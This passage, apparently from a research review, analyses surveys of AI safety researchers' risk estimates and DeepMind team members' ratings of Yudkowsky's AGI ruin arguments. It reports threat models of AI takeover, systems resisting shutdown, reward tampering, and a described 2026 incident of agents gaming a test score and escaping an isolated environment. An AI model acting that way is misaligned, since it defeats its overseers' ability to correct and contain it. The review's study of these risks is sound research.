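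The answers also depended on how respondents pictured the comparison world. One person, who answered 15% and 30%, asked whether the ten thousand researchers would build the first AGI themselves or give a blueprint to other people, who might not follow it. They assumed the blueprint, but said that if the researchers did the building, their first answer would be about the same as their second. Another respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, thought that a civilisation patient enough to stop everything for such a project would have the slack to remove most of the risk anyway.

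### Why the surveys don't form a trend

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked for a probability of existential catastrophe due to AI, so there are three sets of figures from people in the safety field.

| Survey | Outcome | Cause | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe | AI, including its misuse | Any time | 10% | 23% |
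| The same | The same | The same | Within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, May 2021, first question | Future drastically worse than it could have been | Too little technical safety research | Any time | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, second question | The same | AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted | Any time | 30% | about 40% |
| Summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

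The median answer tripled between 2020 and 2021 and then fell a little, but it is hard to believe that worry tripled too. Many of the same people probably received both surveys, nine months apart, and Clarke's broader question should have drawn the higher answers.

The difference probably came from how the organisers ran the surveys, and they discussed several possible reasons when the results appeared. Of the 27 respondents to Bensinger's survey who named an employer, at least five worked at MIRI, where pessimism is common, against one of 43 in Clarke's. That explains at most part of the difference, because the median for Bensinger's second question is still 26% without the respondents who worked at MIRI or named no employer. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may also sound more likely than an existential catastrophe, even though the organisers meant roughly the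 same thing by the two phrases. Some of Clarke's respondents may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction, although the definition said otherwise. Clarke's respondents also chose a number from a list, while Bensinger's wrote their own.

If differences of this kind can move a median by twenty points in nine months, nobody can conclude anything from the five-point gap between Bensinger's second question and the Summit's. The two surveys differ in every column of the table, and some of the differences would raise the Summit figure while others would lower it. The Summit's question leaves the cause open, so it includes disasters that have nothing to do with AI. It also excludes disasters after 2100, although this probably matters little, since no respondent's 50% date for AGI was later than 2045. Bensinger's outcome includes a pleasant future that falls far short of what was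 possible, which may be neither extinction nor disempowerment. Bensinger wrote to researchers at a few organisations, whereas the Summit brought together leaders, many of whom work on policy or funding.

Suppose a researcher pictures a hundred equally likely futures and holds the same beliefs in 2021 and 2026. She sorts the futures as follows, where "yes" means she counts a future when answering a question.

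| What happens | Futures out of 100 | Bensinger's first question | Bensinger's second question | Summit question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes control before 2100, and a huge research effort would have prevented it | 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| Misaligned AI takes control before 2100 because builders ignore methods that work | 10 | no | yes | yes |
| Misaligned AI takes control after 2100, and a huge research effort would have prevented it | 5 | yes | yes | no |
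| Before 2100, a small group uses obedient AI to rule everyone else for good | 8 | no | no | yes |
| Before 2100, people hand control for good to AI systems that treat them well | 6 | no | no | yes |
| A war or pandemic in which AI plays no part kills everyone before 2100 | 3 | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 56 | no | no | no |
| **Her answer** | | **17%** | **27%** | **39%** |

If she reads "permanent human disempowerment" more narrowly, as losing control to AI systems that keep none of humanity's values, the fourth and fifth rows drop out of the last column and her answer to the Summit question falls to 25%. Her 2021 answer was 27%, so she would seem much more worried on the broader reading and slightly less worried on the narrower one, even though her views had not changed.

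### Ambiguous words

Respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment and whether it would be bad. One person at the Summit did not count a future without humans as they exist today as disempowerment, as long as people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. A third asked how much control most people have over what they do with their time even now.

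The phrase "drastically less" caused similar trouble in Bensinger's survey. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, said the phrase could describe either a wonderful future that might have been even better or the end of the world, and that 20% was an attempt to split the difference. Bensinger himself would count losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach as "drastically less". The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition many in the field follow, reserves "existential catastrophe" for cases in which most of humanity's potential is lost. When readers raised this, Bensinger said he had left the threshold vague because many disasters caused by AGI would destroy nearly everything of value, so the exact figure is unimportant. He agreed that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

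Some respondents estimated how much their answers depended on how they read the question. One gave 50% to the second question but noted that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56% but would have said 38% if they had taken the phrase about what deployers "wanted/intended" literally. A third would have gone from 96% to 85%. The first respondent's 35-point difference is almost as wide as the Summit's interquartile range.

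Outcomes that sound alike can also have very different probabilities. One commenter on the Summit results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction at about 25%, counting deaths over the following 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction, which could be mistaken for disagreement with the 35% estimate if the figures were quoted separately.

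*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets a lower threshold for disaster, reports how 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, so a bad enough year of cyberattacks might reach the financial threshold without threatening anyone's survival.

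Reports of an estimate can also change its time period. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, gives Evan Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% "within the next decade". The summary above the article has "this decade", which would end several years sooner.

### Anchoring and unstable answers

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or range one has just seen. Clarke's respondents chose from a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, one of which was 100%. Bensinger argued that having so many closely spaced options at the bottom made low answers seem normal. He thought the order of the list, with low numbers first, mattered less. His own survey may have had the opposite bias, because some respondents had been following the forum argument.

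Estimates can also differ widely when the setting changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted a question from Grace and colleagues' survey for a Harvard audience at a public debate on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, against 5% for the machine learning researchers in the original survey. The adapted question offered bands instead of a blank space and added a remark about AI development going on "unimpeded". The respondents had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the original survey. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, and the choice of audience alone may account for most of the difference.

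Many of Bensinger's respondents said that their numbers were uncertain or unstable, or that they might give different ones if they thought for longer. One gave ranges instead of single figures, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

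Neither Bensinger nor the Summit's organisers separated respondents' own conclusions from estimates already adjusted towards their colleagues' views, so their results mix the two. If many respondents adjusted, 59 answers contain much less information than 59 independent judgements would. One reader suggested that organisers ask for two probabilities, one based only on the respondent's own reasoning and one that also takes account of what other informed people think. The reader expected the second set of answers to lie closer together.

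### Social pressure

A researcher who filled in the 2020 survey later remembered feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities, because they feared making themselves or the community look weird. They gave them anyway, but it felt odd to put 65% on things that they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They had also twice noticed themselves giving lower estimates than usual for the arrival of advanced AI when talking to people whom a high number might put off.

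Bensinger thought that pressure to understate the risk was common. He wrote that people who call a risk small but worth attention sound like careful scientists, while those who call it large sound like cranks. If he is right, we should expect people to give higher estimates in anonymous surveys than under their own names.

The evidence in 2021 was mixed on whether people hold back in public. A reader who kept a database of estimates found that Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen. Most of the others were public estimates by people at the same organisations, which fits the idea that they hold back. But three earlier anonymous surveys, including Clarke's, also produced lower numbers than Bensinger's, so anonymity cannot be the whole explanation.

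Jacob Coxon made a similar charge when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and he said that he heard the same people express fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but an anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies could test the claim if the staff trusted the anonymity.

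Social pressure can also push numbers up. In a group whose members joined because they think the danger is real, someone who answers 2% may feel as awkward as someone who answers 65% elsewhere. Some of Bensinger's respondents may have wanted to please an organiser they knew was worried. He noticed that people who gave high probabilities left many more comments than people who gave low ones. He didn't know why, but it means the recorded reasons come disproportionately from worried respondents.

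### Since the Summit

No survey of safety researchers published since the Summit's seems to have asked for a probability of catastrophe. CaML's polls in mid-2026 asked how far people agreed with statements. Since then, individual researchers have given their own estimates, many of them prompted by Coxon's resignation. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at the first two, compared the odds of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high".

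Palisade says that its interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, and those who agreed to appear were mostly people who had views they wanted to share. In a discussion of whether such warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary. Other researchers avoid giving numbers. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now speaks of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), but "meaningful" could mean 5% or 40%.

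### Machine learning researchers, for contrast

Machine learning researchers in general give lower probabilities. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors who publish at leading conferences and in leading journals four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that these authors gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question describes a similar outcome to the Summit's but specifies AI as the cause. The Summit figures are still about twice as high, probably mostly because of who answered.

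AI Impacts repeats its questions, so its results come closer to showing a trend than any survey of the safety field does. The median estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which suggests a smaller change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when a few answers change. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, pooling the three wordings of the question. If 49% had, the median would have been below 10%.

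These researchers' answers also depend on how questions are worded. In the 2023 round, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on the wording, according to a passage of the study quoted by IFLScience. In 2024, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

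Despite the large sample, there are doubts about who answered. About 10% of the authors AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, as in the much smaller IAPS survey. The organisers also think the sample contains too few people from frontier companies, which publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts finds respondents. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else.

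## Do they think the field is on track, and do they know what their colleagues think?

AE Studio asked respondents to rate each of its statements about the field twice. They first rated it as their own view, for example "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment". Later in the form, they rated it again with the opening "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes". Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, used the first set of answers to check the accuracy of the second.

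### Not on track, but not hopeless

Most of the roughly 125 respondents did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Most also did not think that it covers the space of plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues chart both results and describe them without percentages. They also released the anonymised answers and their analysis tool's code in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can count or filter the answers.

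In AE Studio's survey, more than 60% of respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", a figure AE Studio elsewhere rounds to two-thirds. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the statement combines two positions but allows only one answer. Someone who wants companies to slow down but opposes a full stop has to agree with it, as does someone who wants every large training run halted tomorrow. AE Studio replied that it wanted to know whether researchers find the present pace acceptable, and that the "or" doesn't affect this. That is a fair defence of the question, but it means the figure is an upper limit on support for a pause among these respondents, and actual support is unknown.

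Another commenter used the public tool to split respondents by whether they had published a paper on alignment. About 55% of those who had published supported pausing or slowing, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, and they answered a similar statement about superintelligence in much the same way. AE Studio had already collected many answers by 9 March 2024, so the five years end in early 2029. More than half of the sample also doubted that the field was on track, so some people must have held both views. Since these people did not expect AGI within five years, they presumably believe the work is going too slowly or in the wrong direction even for a longer deadline.

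The low ratings for coverage support AE Studio's case for neglected approaches, since a respondent who thinks the existing agendas leave out much of the problem will probably want new ones. The answers about whether the field is on track support that case less well, because a researcher who likes the existing agendas but thinks they need ten times the staff would also say the field isn't.

Respondents were more hopeful about significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be, which seems to contradict the gloomier results. Berg and colleagues add that respondents were "at the very least" not explicitly pessimistic, which suggests that many answers lay near the middle of the scale.

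The two results fit together because "solve" means much more than "significant progress". Solving alignment before AGI would itself be significant progress, so a consistent person must think progress at least as likely as a solution, and may think it far more likely. A researcher might give a 75% chance that the field will learn to supervise systems about as capable as their overseers, and a 15% chance that it will learn to supervise far more capable ones. She would agree with the hopeful statement and disagree that the field is on track. Whether her view is good news depends on what partial progress would achieve, for instance whether methods that work on the first AGI would keep it safe long enough for people to find better ones. AE Studio's statements do not cover that.

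The EA Forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* shows the same mixture in one person. Its author writes "We're not on track" and complains that hardly anyone works on the core difficulty of supervising models that surpass people. The author thinks many researchers do theory with little connection to real models, and that most of the others work on techniques that will predictably fail for superhuman systems. Yet the author denies being a doomer like Yudkowsky. The complaint is that too few people are trying, a problem that more people could fix.

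### What they got wrong about one another

The second set of ratings shows that respondents knew their colleagues' tastes in research well and some of their other opinions badly.

| Statement or question | Respondents' own views | What they thought the community believed |
|---|---|---|
| Which research directions are promising | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |
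| AGI will arrive within five years | Most did not expect it | Most expect it |
| Alignment research that might also advance capabilities should not be done | Mostly disagreed | Mostly agree |
| Advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | Mostly disagreed | Mostly agree |
| The field will make significant progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not very hopeful |
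| Alignment should be more multidisciplinary | Over 55% agreed | Lukewarm |

"Capabilities" here means what AI systems can do, as opposed to whether they do what people want. Some safety work improves both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. People in the field have long argued about whether to do such work. Respondents thought their colleagues opposed it, but most did not. Berg and colleagues suggest this is because researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that safety work can hardly speed them up. The wording of the statement may be enough to explain the result, though. Nearly all AI research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities, so anyone who agreed would be ruling out most of the field, possibly including their own job. Two respondents also complained that these statements were unclear.

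Respondents also overestimated how highly the community values raw intelligence, and underestimated how highly it values a strong work ethic and the ability to work with others. The size of the first error is hard to determine, because AE Studio also surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism movement with the same design and published the results in two versions. The longer version reports an overestimate by a factor of about 2.5 for the effective altruists, who made the largest error. The shorter version, on the company's own site, gives the same figure but covers only alignment researchers.

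### Could the scale explain it?

Berg and colleagues were most surprised by these errors, and recommend that the community regularly check how well its members know each other's views, much as forecasters improve by comparing their predictions with outcomes. But researchers would first need to rule out a simpler explanation, that people use a five-point scale differently when guessing a group's answers than when giving their own.

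Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 25 strongly disagree with a statement, 25 somewhat disagree, 10 are neutral, 20 somewhat agree and 20 strongly agree, and that they all know these numbers. If asked what the community as a whole believes, most would sensibly choose "neutral". Their own answers would be spread across the whole scale and their guesses would cluster in the middle, so charts of the two would look quite different even though nobody had made a mistake.

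The answer scale can also make respondents' guesses about the field look too extreme. If 65% of the field mildly supports a policy, a well-informed respondent may "strongly agree" that the community supports it, because they are sure that the majority does. Their answer then reflects how sure they are of the group's view, whereas in the first round the same answer reflected how strongly they held their own. Berg and colleagues concede that respondents may have understood "as a whole" in different ways, and suggest that a later survey could ask people to predict the full spread of answers.

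Effects like these can pull the guesses towards neutral or push them away from it, but they should not move them to the other side. The last row of the table is therefore weak evidence that respondents misjudged their colleagues, because most of them agreed with the statement and guessed that the community was lukewarm, which is what a pull towards neutral would produce. The result on progress is doubtful for the same reason, since the answers may have been near neutral to begin with. The AGI dates and the two statements about capabilities are much harder to explain this way, because most respondents leaned one way and expected their colleagues to lean the other.

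Respondents were asked to guess the views of the whole community, but their guesses were scored against the answers of the 125 people who took the survey. If those 125 people were unrepresentative, guesses that were right about the field would be marked wrong.

This seems to have happened in AE Studio's other survey. The effective altruists rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 as a cause, but guessed that the community would rate it 4.43. A commenter from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the movement, replied that AI risk ranks well above animal welfare and about level with global poverty in its much larger samples, and higher still among the most involved members. AE Studio answered that the surveys had asked different people different questions, since a cause can be "promising" without deserving the most money. It also argued that its finding was real because its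 respondents' guesses were closer to Rethink Priorities' 2020 results than their own ratings were, but this could equally mean that the guesses were accurate and the 250 respondents were unrepresentative.

No larger survey of alignment researchers allows the same check, but a survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, who were more senior, allows a partial one for AGI dates. In February 2026, 22% of the 59 respondents put at least a 50% chance on AGI by 2030, a little under five years away. Most of these leaders did not expect AGI within five years, which matches what AE Studio's respondents believed themselves rather than what they thought others believed. The comparison is loose because the Summit's definition of AGI included manual jobs.

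If the errors are real, they probably arise because researchers can see one another's work more easily than one another's opinions. A newcomer can learn which directions are popular from papers, job adverts and grants, and will rank them correctly without asking. Pay and publications don't show when people expect AGI or how hopeful they feel, so the newcomer has to infer this from those who talk about it most. In written comments, AE Studio's respondents described the community as small, insular and too much influenced by a few leading thinkers. (AE Studio had a language model summarise the comments because the company had strong views of its own.) If a few prominent writers expect AGI soon, someone who takes their opinions to be typical will guess that the rest of the field does too.

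The company was looking for something like the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how much others share one's views. In the table, respondents instead held one view and thought that most of their colleagues held another, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. This can persist because a researcher who believes that everyone else expects AGI by 2029 may not say that she doesn't.

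But the published comparison uses group totals, and individuals may still have assumed that their colleagues agreed with them. For example, the people who expected AGI soon may have been the most confident that everyone did. The public data could settle this because it includes each person's own rating and their guess about their colleagues' views.

### Guessing Bensinger's results

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey also provides a small test of how well researchers can predict their colleagues' views. As described earlier, he predicted that at least 80% of one group would put the risk above 10%, and 11 of 19 (58%) did. He reached this prediction in discussion with a researcher outside MIRI whose judgement he trusted, so it was not purely an insider's impression.

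The sample is only 19 people, but chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If the true share were 80% and the 19 were a random sample, 11 or fewer would meet the threshold only about 2% of the time. The exact threshold matters more. According to the notes to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, at least two of the eight who didn't meet it, one from CHAI and one from FHI, answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted "10% or more", the count would have been at least 13 of 19, or 68%, which is closer to 80% but still short.

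Before he published the results, Bensinger posted the questions and his method on the EA Forum and invited readers to predict the answers. One reader, whose own answer to the first question was about 4%, expected MIRI staff to make up a quarter of the respondents and to give 40% on average, and everyone else to give 7%. His final guess for that question was a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. The actual mean was about 30% and the median about 20%.

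| Answers to the first question | Reader's guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean among MIRI staff | 40% | 70% |
| Mean among people at the other organisations | 7% | about 19% |
| Median among people at the other organisations | 5% | 10% |
| MIRI's share of respondents who named an employer | about 25% | 19% |

The reader overestimated how many respondents would come from the gloomiest organisation, which alone would have made his forecast too high. But his forecast was too low, because both groups were much more worried than he expected. A second reader guessed an average of around 20% for each question, but the results were about 30% and 40%.

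Bensinger, who rates the risk as high, expected more alarm than he found, and a reader who rated it as low expected less. Both erred toward their own opinions, as the false consensus effect would predict. AE Studio's respondents, as a group, erred in the opposite direction. Two forecasters are not much evidence, and they had a harder task than AE Studio's respondents. They had to name a number, so they could be wrong by a factor of two and still be right about which way opinion leaned.

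### How well is alignment going in 2026?

Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security wrote memos for one another, and the organisers list how well alignment is going as one of the main points of debate. Some attendees thought that alignment might be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Others thought that current models are meaningfully misaligned and that the same faults in a much more capable system would threaten humanity's existence.

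The organisers do not say how many memos took each side, and the survey did not ask its 59 respondents to choose a side. Undecided people probably did not write about the question, so the debate mostly reflects those with strong views. A language model wrote most of the organisers' summary, although the organisers checked its claims by hand. The summary shows that leaders disagree, but not whether they split evenly or a few people disagreed with everyone else.

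The arguments in the memos are also about how aligned today's models are, which isn't the question AE Studio asked. A researcher can be pleased with current models and still think the field will fall behind.

The attendees also disagreed about having AI systems do the remaining alignment research. Some treated this as a workable strategy in their memos, while others asked how it differs from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. This disagreement is connected to the previous one, because the strategy needs models that are already aligned well enough for people to trust their research. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory from the month after the Summit, a technical researcher writes that present models are not good enough for this. He also does not think that solving alignment depends on one clever idea. He wants methods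 that turn additional computing power into models that follow intentions better, are more honest and are easier to monitor, and he expects developing them to take many rounds of experiments. He thinks AI can help with those experiments, but that the field cannot wait for AI to solve the problem.

In AE Studio's terms, this author would probably disagree that the field is on track but agree that it can make significant progress. His is only one opinion, though. No survey has repeated AE Studio's two-part question since 2024, so nobody knows whether doubts have grown or shrunk across the field, or whether researchers now guess one another's views more accurately.

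The signatures on an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) don't show what share of the field agrees with it. A researcher who didn't sign may oppose the letter, support it but dislike one sentence, worry about an employer's reaction, or never have seen it. If 300 alignment researchers signed such a letter, that would be half of the estimated 600 people in technical AI safety, but the views of the other half would still be unknown. AE Studio's form also recorded people who disagreed, so its results include the share who favored pausing or slowing, though only among those who chose to fill it in.

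An advantage of signatures is that readers can check who signed and where they work. Signing also carries some personal risk, unlike ticking "somewhat agree" on an anonymous form. An organiser with a list like Clarke's could combine a survey with a letter by showing everyone on the list the letter's text and asking, in confidence, whether they agree with it and whether they would sign.

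## Which arguments for difficulty, and which paths to failure, do they accept?

Two researchers who both put the risk at 20% may have different disasters in mind. Three projects looked at researchers' reasons. Members of DeepMind's alignment team rated a pessimist's arguments claim by claim. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked which kind of catastrophe was most likely, and Euan McLean asked 17 people to describe how a catastrophe might happen.

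### Yudkowsky's list

Eliezer Yudkowsky published his list of 43 points in June 2022. Its main argument is roughly as follows. AI will not stop at human ability, and a system far beyond it could overpower us. The world will not agree to refrain from building such systems, so whoever builds one first must use it to stop everyone else, and a system strong enough to do that could also kill everybody. Its developers have to align it on the first attempt, with methods they could test only on weaker systems. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its developers reward, and nobody can tell from its internal workings which goals it has. The field mostly works on easier problems.

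Paul Christiano replied about a week later, accepting about half of the list and disputing most of the rest. The DeepMind members who took part in August were joining a public argument that was already two months old, and some of their comments cite his reply.

The eight respondents had a label and a summary of a sentence or two for each point, but some worked from Yudkowsky's full text instead. The difference matters when a rating depends on a word like "sufficiently". The results tables sort each row from agree to disagree, so a column doesn't follow one person, and readers can't tell whether the same people rejected different claims.

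*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists nine claims with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and sixteen that divided the team. The other fourteen claims are in none of these groups. With eight respondents, one person changing their mind would move the share who agree by 12.5 points, so the boundaries between the groups are not sharp.

### What the team accepted and rejected

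The widely accepted claims mostly describe what a powerful, badly aligned system would be like. One is that AI can surpass human ability and learn from less evidence than people need. One member strongly agreed and thought this might be a major source of disagreement with machine learning researchers in general. Another agreed but did not expect a sudden jump.

The team also agreed that an unaligned system with sufficiently high capabilities could take over the world even with only a modest channel for influencing it. One member remarked that this claim depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently high". Another thought that a system limited to writing text could probably manage it if many people followed its advice without question and its developers were careless, but doubted that a takeover would happen the way Yudkowsky imagines.

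Two of the accepted claims are about training. The first is that training a system on an exact and simple objective does not produce a system that pursues that objective. The system may instead pursue something that was only correlated with the objective during training. One member objected to the wording because training on an objective usually does make a system pursue it more, even if it doesn't automatically produce the intended goal. The second claim is that developers have no reliable signal of whether an output is aligned, so they have nothing exact to train on.

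Another accepted claim is that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by their expected results. A system that pursues some result has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the result once it is off. One member accepted this but thought developers could avoid building systems that reason this way without limit. Another rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's further view, that every system tends towards pure consequentialism.

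The other claims respondents accept are that a system's skills will spread to problems its developers would rather it couldn't solve, that it will find options nobody foresaw, that some problems will first appear only in dangerous settings, and that human operators have too many weaknesses to contain anything but fairly weak systems.

The team rejected four claims, mostly about how people should respond. The most important is that somebody must align an AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a large task that prevents everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Members thought the period of acute risk does need to end, but not through one drastic move by a few people. One preferred using AGI to explain the risks of misalignment, improve regulation or speed up alignment research relative to other AI research. This member also thought only a tiny group would want to build an extremely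 ambitious AGI, while most of the world would favour more limited systems. The organiser said in the comments that most of the team thought a pivotal act was unlikely to be necessary, and also disagreed with the idea on normative grounds.

Yudkowsky also claims that researchers confuse two approaches, building a corrigible system and building one that acts by itself on humanity's behalf, and that neither is solvable. Members agreed that the approaches differ but did not think their colleagues confuse them. They work on corrigible systems and think the difficulties may be possible to overcome.

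The third rejected claim is that nobody knows how to train people to notice fatal problems without Yudkowsky pointing them out. One member called it "wild" to suppose that progress depends on somebody inventing all the arguments alone, since no existing research field works that way. The fourth is that a world that was going to survive would already have a plan. A member replied that either a plan exists or many surviving worlds don't have one.

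### Where the team split

The table gives reasons from both sides for six of the sixteen claims that divided the team.

| Claim | A reason to accept it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or narrow AI is not enough | It would not end the period of acute risk | It could help people cooperate |
| Many alignment problems will not show up in systems too weak to be dangerous | Differences in degree will turn into differences in kind | Researchers can look for early examples, such as systems that tamper with their own reward |
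| Capabilities will grow fast and break many safeguards at once | Once AI reaches about human level, AI research will speed up sharply | Fast gains are not likely |
| Nobody knows how to give a system particular inner properties, or check for them | Interpretability tools are not good enough yet | Better interpretability tools could solve this |
| AI systems think in utterly alien ways | This holds for highly intelligent systems | AI may learn the same natural categories that people use |
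| A group of very intelligent agents can behave as a single agent | Such agents are unlikely to play the game that people intended | This may not hold when two AI systems debate each other and a person judges |

The sixteen splits probably overlap. One disputed claim is that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Several members weren't sure, and one thought that cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough, or at least gain time. Three other disputed claims depend on this one: that narrow AI is insufficient, that nothing weak can carry out a pivotal act, and that developers will have to run their system in a regime where it could kill everyone. Members made their agreement with these conditional on earlier claims or added caveats about cooperation. Disagreement about whether the world can decide not to build AGI could therefore explain much of the disagreement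 about strategy.

The team listed cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. Besides cooperation, the list includes whether capabilities will increase smoothly, whether developers will know how capable their models are, and whether systems will become useful for alignment research before they become good at deception. One commenter suggested a deeper crux, whether researchers have to foresee the problems or can learn from them as they appear.

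Members who rate the claims identically can still disagree about the risk, because the claims can combine in two ways. If the case for disaster needs eight independent claims, each 80% likely, the probability that all eight hold is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the eight claims instead describe separate obstacles, and developers have an independent 80% chance of getting past each, they get past all eight only 17% of the time, so they fail 83% of the time. Yudkowsky's strategic claims mostly combine in the first way, since denying one weakens those that depend on it. Many of his technical claims combine in the second. Someone who rejects the strategic claims may therefore accept most of the technical ones and still expect things to go well, because nobody would have to face every obstacle at full strength on a first attempt.

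### What has changed since 2022

The organiser later reviewed the poll in light of developments in 2023. She expected the team's opinions to be about the same or somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. Progress on governance had made her more hopeful about cooperation. Models seemed to be becoming useful for alignment research slightly sooner than they were becoming good at deception, although she warned that this could change. Language models also seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability".

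Both sides can cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It supports the members who expected to see demonstrations of alignment problems before systems became powerful enough to be fatal. It also supports Yudkowsky, because the agents pursued a high score rather than the purpose of the test and escaped an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated.

In April 2026, LessWrong readers argued over how well the list had held up, including some of the claims that the team accepted in 2022. Critics said that companies spend billions of dollars training models for particular tasks and that the models improve much faster at those tasks than at others, so skills spread less readily than Yudkowsky claimed. Defenders replied that nobody can push one skill far ahead without raising the rest. They added that the skills that improve fastest have results that are easy to check, which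 they saw as a bad sign for alignment research. On corrigibility, critics observed that current AI agents accept new instructions mid-task without resisting. A defender thought it was too early to tell, since these systems are not yet coherent enough to defend a goal.

Yudkowsky's position on cooperation seems to have moved as well. He now argues for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, which would be pointless if countries could not cooperate. One defender saw no contradiction, because Yudkowsky's claim in 2022 was that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress stop everywhere.

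DeepMind's views are also better documented now. About six weeks before the poll appeared, Ramana Kumar discussed one of the disputed claims, that capabilities will generalise further than alignment, in a post collected in Vika (2022), *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. In April 2025 the company published a paper on AGI safety that concentrates on preventing misuse and identifying dangerous capabilities early, according to Fortune (2025). The paper gives some support to the team members who rejected the claim that there was no plan. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told the magazine that the effort was admirable but that "much more is needed".

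Rohin Shah's remark that no argument shows that catastrophically misaligned goals arise by default need not conflict with the poll, because a person can accept that training doesn't guarantee the intended goal and still doubt that the resulting goal will be disastrous. Nobody outside the team knows whether Shah was one of the eight. In Wiblin's interview, he described a more ordinary difficulty, which is that training a model has to satisfy about a hundred constraints, and a change meant to improve one, such as safety, has unexpected side effects on others. A research scientist on the company's scalable alignment team was more optimistic, saying in a talk that getting an AI system to prioritise the intended goals is not hard as a question of computer science. A reader answered that MIRI had worked on the problem for two decades without solving it.

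### Five scenarios and "other"

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible. The answers are conditional probabilities, so they reveal nothing about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% can give the same answers as someone who puts it at 90%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes five scenarios:

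- "Superintelligence", after the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value.
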